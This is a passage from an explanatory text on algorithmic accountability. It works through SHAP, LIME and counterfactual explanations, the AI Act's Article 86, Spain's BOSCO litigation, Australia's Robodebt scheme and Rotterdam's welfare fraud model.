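Only four combinations exist here. Suppose the applicant's own data get full weight, a copy with one fact changed gets half, and the copy with both changed gets a quarter. The best-fitting sum then gives 30 points for the address and 40 for the job, plus a starting value of 6.7. It predicts 76.7 for the applicant, slightly below the true 80, because no plain sum can reproduce how the facts reinforce each other. If all four combinations get equal weight, the points for address and job fall to 25 and 35. If the weight drops almost to nothing with each changed fact, they rise towards 40 and 50. Somebody has to choose how quickly the weights fall, because the model does not determine it.

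Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how partners should divide their joint earnings when each one's contribution depends on who has already joined. He proposed working out what each partner adds in every possible order of joining and paying them the average. SHAP treats the features as the partners and the score as the earnings to be divided.

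Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the address first raises the score from 20 to 30, and adding the job then raises it to 80. Adding the job first raises the score from 20 to 40, and adding the address then raises it to 80.

Credit for A = ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 25

Credit for B = ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 35

The credits add up to 60, the gap between the applicant's 80 and the starting 20. LIME's credits need not add up this way. Calculating SHAP's credits exactly can take a lot of computation because even ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP software relies on shortcuts and estimates.

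The starting score of 20 depends on the choice of a reference person or group, called the baseline. Most models cannot run with a fact missing, so SHAP fills the gap with a value from the baseline. The calculation above used someone with neither a long-standing address nor a steady job. Suppose the lender instead uses its typical customer, who has a steady job but moved recently. The starting score is then 40. Adding the applicant's job changes nothing, because the baseline customer has one too. Adding the address raises the score to 80, so the address gets all 40 points of credit.

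If the baseline customer has the address but not the job, the job gets 50 and the address gets 0. If half the reference group has neither the address nor the job and the other half has only the job, SHAP averages the two results and credits the address with 32.5 and the job with 17.5. The model, the applicant and the score of 80 are the same in every case. Each answer is correct for the comparison it uses, so a letter that reports the credits without the baseline leaves out part of the result.

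Counterfactuals skip the division of credit. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company could give them without revealing its model. The program looks for changed data x′ that give the desired result y′ while staying close to the person's real data x. It does this by making the following sum small:

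λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures how far the changed data are from the real data, and λ sets the weight on reaching the result. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with a long-standing address and no job scores 30, and the counterfactual is a steady job, which would raise the score to 80. An applicant with neither would need both.

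When a model uses dozens of features, many different changes may lead to acceptance. The company must decide which changes to report and how to measure their size, for instance whether another year at the same address is a smaller change than another €100 of income. A counterfactual based on the applicant's age can be true but useless, because applicants can't change their age.

### Explanations in a dispute

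Only the counterfactual can be checked by running the lender's model once more. LIME's formula is a second model that may misrepresent the lender's, as Rudin warned of post-hoc explanations in general. SHAP's figures come from the lender's model but depend on a baseline. A court that wants to know what the lender "actually applied" has to consider these differences.

The lender also has a stake in the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. A developer looking for faults in a model has every reason to try several explanation methods and take an odd result seriously, whereas a company defending a refusal wants the customer to accept it. The company chooses the method, the settings and the reference data, and the customer usually has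 no independent truth to test those choices against. The paper concludes that post-hoc methods cannot deliver the transparency the law seeks in such disputes. Other researchers have shown that an operator can deliberately make explanations misleading, but the problem remains even when the operator acts in good faith.

Explanations can also conflict in ordinary use. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including COMPAS records and German credit files. The methods often identified different features as most important for the same prediction. Data scientists told the researchers they met such conflicts in their work, and they tended to resolve them by rules of thumb. Two experts in a lawsuit could therefore each apply a respected method correctly and give the judge different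 reasons for the same refusal.

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues found a more basic limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). They studied methods, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the gap between the person's score and the baseline score. In these methods, the credits for the sum of two models also equal the sum of the credits for each. They proved that, for flexible types of model such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small rise in a feature would raise or lower the score.

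For example, suppose a model uses only income, the baseline customer earns €2,000 a month, and an applicant who earns €3,000 scores 10 points more. The method must credit income with 10 points. But the score may have peaked at €2,800 and be falling again by €3,000, so that earning more would lower it. The credit is 10 points either way, so an applicant who reads it as advice to earn more may be wrong.

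The theorem shows what can go wrong, though many models behave more simply than its examples. The practical lesson is to decide on the question first and then test it directly on the model. To learn what a further €100 would do, one adds €100 and runs the model again. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved a further limit in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2023): no attribution method can, for every model, both point people towards a change that would help them and give nearly identical people nearly identical explanations. Two people with almost the same file may therefore receive quite different explanations without either being faulty.

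Bordt has since proposed a more modest use for these methods. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2025), written with Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, treats explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function. An average and a median can differ without either being wrong, and each is informative to someone who knows what it measures. On this view, LIME's 30 and SHAP's 25 can differ without either method having malfunctioned. This answers the charge that the methods are meaningless, but it helps CK little, because she would have to know which question the agency had chosen to answer and whether it was the one that mattered to her.

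A post-hoc explanation from an interested party is therefore weak evidence until someone independent can rerun the model. A court could require the company to name the method, baseline and settings, and have an expert repeat the calculation. For a counterfactual, the expert needs only query access and the person's file. But an authority or court that can run the model can also test it directly, so it has less need for the company's explanation. The Court of Justice requires companies that claim secrecy to submit the material to an authority or court. A company that instead sends a convincing but inaccurate letter does not face this requirement. Data protection authorities have a general power under the GDPR to obtain all the information they need from a company, so whether such a letter is checked depends largely on whether they use that power.

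### Article 86 and the decisions officials make

The GDPR right has another gap, because it usually does not cover decisions in which a model only advises an official. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, reaches some of these cases. The text published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets several conditions:

- The decision relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. Critical infrastructure is on the list, but Article 86 leaves it out.
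- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or welfare office, so the person knows whom to ask. But a deployer that bought the system may not understand it either, and outsiders may be unable to check its account of the system's role, as with the Loomis judge's statement that the score had made no difference. Experiments have also tested whether an explanation helps the officer notice a model's mistakes.

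Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations that campaigned for the article, therefore expects Article 86 not to apply wherever the GDPR right does. BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should also guide the reading of Article 86, since both provisions refer to meaningful information or explanations and serve people who want to challenge a decision. That reading is plausible, but the Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR and did not rule on Article 86 in that judgment. BEUC also wants EU guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse one.

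Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. In July 2026, days before the deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of the Act but left the EU's powers over general-purpose models in place. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers took only about nine months to turn the Commission's proposal into law.

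The regulation defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except for one paragraph about guidelines. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment tools, as the National Law Review notes. The regulation neither defers nor amends Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on paper the article's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

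In practice, Article 86 depends on the deferred sections. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission told national delegations that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply. Even if Article 86 applies, it has no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to it. The Commission was describing its own proposal, seven months before the final text, but the adopted regulation works the same way on this point because it also defers Section 1.

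Nobody can say for certain from Annex III alone which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems if the provider documents why they meet certain conditions. Someone refused a loan today could object that Article 86 covers systems "listed in Annex III", and that anybody can read the list. The Commission's reading is stronger, but only the courts can settle the question, and a person cannot safely rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

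If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules begin, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to it only if its design changes significantly from that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A separate rule covers certain large EU databases.

| System on the Annex III list | When its users must comply with the high-risk rules |
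|---|---|
| New from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in use by a public authority | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Already in use by a private company | Only if the design changes significantly |

The deferral in Article 111 applies to the whole Act, including the duty to explain. A welfare office that began using a risk model in 2024 and does not change its design may owe no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030. A bank with an equally old, unchanged model may never owe one. The European Parliament and Council even allow providers to keep selling copies of an unchanged system without new obligations if the first copy lawfully reached the market in time. Until Article 86 applies, a person whose case was decided by an official using a model must rely on national administrative law or show that the official's role was so small that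 the GDPR applies.

### One refusal among thousands

BEUC hopes that explanations under Article 86 will let consumers notice that a system used biased data or was never properly validated. An explanation of one decision can sometimes do this, for example if it names a fact that the law forbids a lender to consider, but usually it cannot. Suppose a lender truthfully tells every rejected applicant that two more years at the same address would have changed the result. Each applicant then has something to dispute, but cannot tell from the explanation that the lender rejects recent immigrants far more often than other people who would have repaid just as reliably.

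To find that out, someone needs the results for a large group, as ProPublica had for COMPAS, and ideally a record of who paid. Credit is harder in one respect, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have paid.

The Vienna court's expert came closest to requesting this kind of material by asking for the list of scores covering a year. The list was meant to let CK verify her own result, and under the Court of Justice's ruling an authority or judge would first decide how much of other people's data she may see. The amended AI Act lets bodies with a mandate to protect fundamental rights seek documents about high-risk systems through the authorities that supervise the market, but CK has no such mandate.

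## BOSCO and Robodebt: rules that can be read

BOSCO and Robodebt follow written rules rather than weights learned from examples. Anyone who knows the rules and the facts of a case can work out the result by hand, so openness should help here if it helps anywhere. BOSCO decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain, and a small nonprofit spent seven years fighting for a right to see its source code. Robodebt calculated welfare debts in Australia by dividing a yearly income by 26. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that this method was unlawful, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

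### Finding errors without the code

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for poorer households. In 2018 the discount was 25 or 40 percent, according to a press release from the competition regulator, CNMC (2018). A household generally qualifies if its income is below a limit that depends on its size and on circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

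People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO on a ministry website. BOSCO compares the details with government records, including tax and social security data. It then reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. The company must follow the result. The Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute over the code, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), notes that a refusal comes without reasons. This protects privacy, since the company does not need to know an applicant's income or whether she has suffered domestic violence, but applicants have no other way to learn the reasons.

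The government tightened the rules in 2017 and made existing recipients apply again by the end of 2018. That summer Civio, a nonprofit that monitors public institutions, built a web calculator with the CNMC. Visitors answer questions about their household and learn whether the law entitles them to the discount. Civio's head of projects, Eva Belmonte, complained in La Marea (2018) that the application process was cumbersome and hard to understand, and that the electricity companies ran its first step.

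The calculator was a second program based on the same regulations, so Civio could use it to test BOSCO from outside. If the calculator accepts someone whom BOSCO refuses, either one of the programs has misapplied the rules or the two used different facts. The comparison does not show which happened, but it identifies cases to investigate.

Civio then obtained two documents through a complaint under Spain's transparency law. One, the functional analysis, describes what the program does and how. The other lists test cases, which pair typical applicant situations with the program's response to each. Civio checked these against the regulations and found that BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it and asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require.

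Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated process, the faulty software and the lack of information about refusals. *Spain*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, estimated that half a million people who may have been eligible were refused. Neither figure shows how many people lost the discount because of a programming error, since some of those refused may not have qualified and some potential beneficiaries never applied.

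Civio had shown, without seeing any code, that the program was faulty. Its method could still miss errors, because a functional analysis describes what the program is supposed to do, and a programmer may have made a mistake in implementing it. Test cases cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

### Seven years in court

Civio had asked the ministry for the source code on 17 September 2018, along with the technical specification, the test results and anything else that explained how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain. In February 2019 the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which handles complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. The council considered the code protected by intellectual property law. AlgorithmWatch repeatedly asked whose copyright disclosure would violate but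 got no answer, according to Techdirt's *Do Citizens Have A Right To See The Algorithms* (2019).

Civio lost in court twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. The first court reasoned that the two documents already showed how the program worked and whether it worked correctly. It added that the legality of a refusal depends on the regulations, whatever the software does, so anyone wrongly refused could prove their entitlement in an appeal. The argument about appeals holds for a single case and resembles Karlan and Kugelberg's argument that a fresh review can replace an explanation. But it relies on people in financial difficulty to appeal individually against refusals that give no reasons.

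The court also thought that when BOSCO could not complete a check, the applicant would only be asked for documents. But the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quoted requires the company to reject the application and pass on the program's reason.

Both courts also accepted the government's evidence on security. The official in charge of the ministry's computer systems testified that an attacker could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach the connected databases or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government cybersecurity body, stated in a report that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

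The Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025. It described access to administrative records as a right under the Spanish constitution, bound up with the democratic state because people need information to take part in public affairs and criticise those in power. Public authorities also have to give reasons for their decisions. When a program decides automatically, the court reasoned, those reasons lie in the parameters written into its code. The program also repeats any error in that code in every similar case.

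The ministry's functional explanation was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check in detail whether the program's instructions matched the law. The court gave this point extra weight because Spain had no independent authority supervising such programs. If Spain creates one with full access, a future government could argue that outsiders no longer need the code.

The court agreed with the government that copyright applied to BOSCO. Civio had argued that the program was in effect a legal text, which copyright does not cover, but conceded at the hearing that it was protected. The court held that this did not settle the matter, because the transparency law requires judges to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest. Copyright mainly protects a creator's work and investment in a market, but the state had written BOSCO itself, for a public purpose, and was not competing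 with anyone.

The court treated security similarly. It could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried risks, but it could reject their conclusion that those risks justified secrecy. If a risk common to all source code were enough, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. The court thought that designers could foresee and reduce most such risks, and that outside scrutiny could expose flaws early. It pointed out that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data.

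Outside scrutiny is less dependable than this suggests. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read the memory of web servers, remained for two years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program whose code anyone could read. Publishing code lets people inspect it, but they still need the time and money to do so. BOSCO at least had an organisation that wanted to inspect its code.

*El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) describes the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency. Civio went further, writing that transparency now applies to any program the administration uses that affects citizens. The court was more cautious and said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code. It ordered access for Civio but not publication, and it suggested conditions the ministry could impose, such as a duty of confidentiality or a ban on passing the code on.

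The ministry had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which listed enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. In August 2026, Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, had the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment available for download, but neither the source code nor any findings based on it. The ministry could since have delivered the code under confidentiality terms, but the only errors Civio has made public are still those it found without the code.

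The delay is not unusual. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that Spain's central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level. A court ruling that declares a right to the code still has to be enforced against the ministry.

### The argument for open public code

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron made the classic argument for opening government software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Officials write a policy in ordinary language, and programmers fill gaps and simplify exceptions as they translate it into code, sometimes without noticing that they have changed the rule. The result works like a new regulation, but without the public notice and comment that US agencies must normally allow before adopting one.

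Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One set of these rules denied health coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. Citron recommended that agencies publish their source code, test their systems, and record the rules applied in each decision. The code matters in this argument because it contains the rules actually applied to people. BOSCO's treatment of widows fits the same pattern.

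Free-software groups have a broader aim. In 2017 the Free Software Foundation Europe launched the campaign "Public Money? Public Code!", which calls for laws requiring publicly funded software to be published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, share and improve it. The argument is partly economic, because agencies could reuse each other's programs instead of paying for the same work twice, and would depend less on a single supplier. Under such a law, Civio would not have had to sue for the code and could have shown it to other experts, which the confidentiality terms suggested by the Tribunal Supremo could prevent.

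The argument for publishing code is strong when the rules are written by hand, because a reader can compare each condition in the program with the corresponding article of the regulation and find an error before it affects anyone. The argument is weaker for a learned model, such as the one Rotterdam later opened to outsiders, because the code does not contain the rule. Even with simple rules, publication leaves open whether the agency runs the published program and whether the program's rules are right.

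### Proving which program ran

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that transparency is neither sufficient nor always necessary for holding a program to account. An agency could publish one program and run another, or change the program after deciding whom it wanted to favour. Even an expert reading the right code may be unable to predict what it does in every situation. Some rules also have to stay secret. If a tax office published exactly how it chooses returns to audit, people could arrange their returns to avoid being chosen.

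The first problem matters for BOSCO because the rules have changed since 2018, when Civio asked for the version then in use. For example, they were changed to include people on a minimum income benefit that Spain introduced in 2020. If the ministry now hands over a program, Civio cannot tell from the code alone whether the same program refused the widows.

The remedy that Kroll and colleagues proposed uses a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a document in a sealed envelope. The agency takes the text of its program, P, and a long random number, r, which it keeps secret. It feeds both into a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of characters:

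C = H(P, r)

The agency publishes C before it decides any cases. Nobody can work backwards from C to the program, and the random number stops people from testing guesses. Changing a single comma in P would give a completely different string. The agency also cannot find a second program that produces the same C, because that would take more computing power than anyone has.

The procedure then runs as follows:

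1. The agency publishes C, with the date.
2. An applicant supplies data x, and the agency runs the program and sends the result y.
3. With the result, the agency sends a proof that it knows some P and r for which H(P, r) = C and P, run on x, gives y.
4. The applicant, or anyone helping her, checks the proof with public software.
5. If a court or supervisor later demands the program, the agency hands over P and r. The court recomputes C and confirms that it has received the program the agency committed to.

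The third step requires a zero-knowledge proof, because the applicant has to be convinced about a program she never sees. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, gave a method that can be illustrated with a map. Suppose an official claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, but does not want to reveal the colouring. She randomly swaps the colours, say red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and covers every region. A checker picks one border, and the official uncovers the two regions on either side.

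If the two colours differ, the checker has learned only that these neighbours have different colours, which is what the official claimed. The official then covers the map, swaps the colours again, and the checker picks another border. If the claim is false, at least one border has matching colours. On a map with 1,000 borders, the checker has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking such a border each round. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that a false claim has survived is at most 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The covers are commitments, so the official cannot change a colour after the checker has picked a border.

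A statement such as "the committed program gives this result on these data" can be rewritten as a map that has a valid colouring only if the statement is true. Practical systems use faster methods and usually need no exchange of questions, but the principle is the same. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program, but this is manageable for a short list of eligibility rules.

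This would answer much of the Spanish government's security argument, because applicants could check that BOSCO had treated them by the same rules as everyone else without anyone publishing the code. But a widow could receive a valid proof that the program had refused her even if the program misapplied the law or used incorrect data about her, because the proof shows only that the agency followed its program. For those problems, Kroll and colleagues rely on design and oversight. Engineers can build a program so that they can prove certain properties in advance, such as that it never uses an applicant's sex, and a court or supervisor can examine the rules. Somebody still has to decide what the law requires and be willing to act on that decision, which took years in Australia.

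### How Robodebt created debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. The amount depends on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight, which they have to report. The tax office receives yearly totals from employers. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, matched the two sets of records by computer and asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or could not produce payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights in which the employer had reported them as working, often the whole year. It then treated the average as their actual income for each fortnight.

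A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The full benefit in this example is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was entitled to the full A$600 each fortnight and owes nothing.

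Averaged over the year, her income appears as A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only

600 − ½ × (1,000 − 150) = A$175.

The system therefore concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,525.

Suppose a second person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the full benefit in the same 13 fortnights and reported no income. This person does owe A$5,525. The yearly total and the benefit record are the same for both people, so no program that uses only those figures can distinguish the two cases. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but it can be badly wrong for the many benefit recipients who have casual or seasonal work, or who claim because they have just lost a job.

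Centrelink staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt passed that work to the recipients. The department went from about 20,000 of these interventions a year to about 20,000 a week by late 2016.

### Who knew it was unlawful

The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its *Report* (2023) called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

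Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. In February 2015 officials told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later included forecast savings of more than A$1 billion but left out the need for legislation. The government approved it.

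The commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that the minister wanted it and that the savings depended on averaging.

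By January 2017, journalists and campaigners had publicly explained the method's arithmetic, and people were posting details of their own false debts online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme that year and criticised its letters and online system, but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's inquiry.

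From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in five cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for the person involved but kept using the method on everyone else. It could have appealed, but that would have risked a public ruling that applied to the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also advised the Department of Social Services that the method was unlawful, but that department left the advice as a draft.

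Courts could stop the scheme, but only if a case lasted long enough for them to decide it. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had a debt of about A$2,750, and the department had already seized her tax refund. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averages alone, and days later conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court then declared her debt unlawful.

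Publishing the source code would have added little, because it would only have confirmed the division by 26, which the public already knew about. The government's own lawyers had warned against the method, but those warnings were in internal documents that the government kept secret. A cryptographic proof that the system followed its program would also have been valid for every false debt, because the system did follow it.

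The commission nevertheless recommended openness for future systems. It wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted a clear route for review and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Separately, it suggested repealing the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected the suggested repeal.

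### Compensation and consequences

In 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action. The judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had to refund that money and drop the remaining claims, and it paid A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. That averages less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

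Refunds could not undo the rest of the harm. Two mothers told the royal commission about their sons, who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

When approving the settlement, Murphy thought the evidence pointed to a blunder rather than a deliberate wrong. The royal commission then obtained the internal advice and questioned ministers and officials in public. The claimants used that evidence to reopen their case, arguing that senior officials had knowingly abused their office. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation, subject to the court's approval.

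Individuals have faced fewer consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could penalise only those still in the service, with measures such as fines and demotions. The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had not properly removed himself from the decision, despite a connection to one of the six. An independent reviewer reconsidered the matter, and the anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in February 2025.

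## Rotterdam: an audit with the code, the model and the training data

Unlike BOSCO, Rotterdam's welfare model learned from past investigations, so no one could tell from the source code alone whom it would flag. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent nearly two years getting the code, the trained model and the training data. With these, its reporters could calculate a score for any person, real or invented, and see which facts raised it.

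Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and each year calls some of them in to check that they still qualify. From 2017 to 2021, it used the model to help choose whom to call in. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over in 2018 and retrained the model annually. Officials ranked all recipients by a risk score between 0 and 1 and referred the top tenth for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city selected about 1,000 a year on average.

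Some people who were checked only had to show papers such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written with Lighthouse Reports, describes investigators searching a mother's laundry, counting toothbrushes and asking her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. The city objects to calling these checks fraud investigations. Its letter to the council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), describes them as periodic conversations that mostly correct mistakes. But a mistake could still lead to someone losing their benefit or being told to repay a large sum.

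### How 500 small trees produce a score

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, how long the person's last relationship lasted and how many emails they had sent the city. Of these inputs, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software recorded a caseworker's written comment as a 1 and an empty field as a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

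The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each with a label for whether the investigation had found an irregularity. The label did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) explains that the available records could not always prove intent.

From these examples, a program built a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a person and ends in a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The program built them one at a time and fitted each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones had left:

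new score = old score + step size × correction from the new tree

In a much smaller example model with a step size of one half, everyone starts at 0.50 because half the people in the training data had an irregularity. The first tree checks whether the person is under 35. For people under 35, it then checks whether they moved house in the last two years. For everyone else, it checks whether they had more than five appointments with the city last year.

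Noor, an invented recipient, is 29, moved last year and had three appointments, so the tree groups her with young people who moved recently. If 70 percent of past cases in that group had an irregularity, the starting score of 0.50 was 0.20 too low for them. The tree adds half of that difference, which raises Noor's score to 0.60.

The second tree sorts people by whether they have passed the Dutch language requirement and whether they have roommates. Noor has not passed and has two roommates. After the first tree, past cases like hers had an average score of 0.58, but 66 percent of them had an irregularity. The second tree adds half of this 0.08 gap, which raises Noor's score to 0.64. In the third tree, the scores in Noor's group are on average 0.06 too high, so the tree subtracts half of that, which lowers her score to 0.61.

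If Noor were 40, the first tree would use her appointments, not her recent move. The effect of one fact therefore depends on the others, and the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. The real model works the same way, but then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

Anyone can follow a single decision tree in the model. The website *rotterdam risk scores*, which lets visitors run the real model, shows a path through one tree. The path includes questions about the person's age when their first child was born and how long they had lived at their address, and it ends in the value 0.0066. Explaining one person's score means combining 500 such values, so the model was still a black box to the people it scored, even after publication.

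### How the reporters got the files

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 records requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code (Lighthouse Reports, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). The city also sent the list of inputs, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. At that stage the reporters could carry out only a partial audit (Lighthouse Reports, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*).

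When the reporters searched the code, the file that calculates the scores was missing. The city refused to release it, arguing that cheats could use it to avoid detection. The reporters replied that people can hardly change most of the inputs, least of all their age, which had the greatest influence on the score. This reply is persuasive for age and gender, but less so for inputs such as the number of emails someone sends.

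The dispute lasted a year, and the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes the compromises the two sides discussed. The city offered to create artificial data on which the reporters could train a similar model. It also offered to let them test the real data on an offline computer in its basement and take away only totals. It withdrew each offer at the last moment. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the reporters' appeal, and its chair asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the model file.

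Rotterdam still refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts showing how each input was distributed. The file containing the charts also contained the individual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city called this a mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep it in a secure place until publication. They also generated artificial records with similar patterns so that others could repeat the tests without using real people's files.

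| Material | How the reporters got it | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Records request | How the city trained the model, and that it had written a test for bias |
| Inputs, evaluations and handbook | Records request | Which personal facts the model used and how poorly it predicted |
| Trained model | Year-long dispute and a hearing | What score any combination of facts produces |
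| Training data without the labels | The city's mistake | Whom the model had learned from and who was missing |

The bias test in the code checks whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status make up too much of the top tenth. The handbook does not mention this test, and the city confirmed that it had not been used. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, told WIRED that staff had run similar tests and found some groups overrepresented. The code alone could not have shown whether anyone ran the test, so the reporters had to ask the city.

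### Comparing groups, then changing one trait

The reporters set the line for high risk at the top tenth of scores in the training data, as the city's own test did. They first compared groups as they were. Women and men, for example, receive equal treatment by this measure if

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man),

which means that the same share of each group scores above the line. A difference does not show that gender caused it, because the women in the data may also be younger or have more children.

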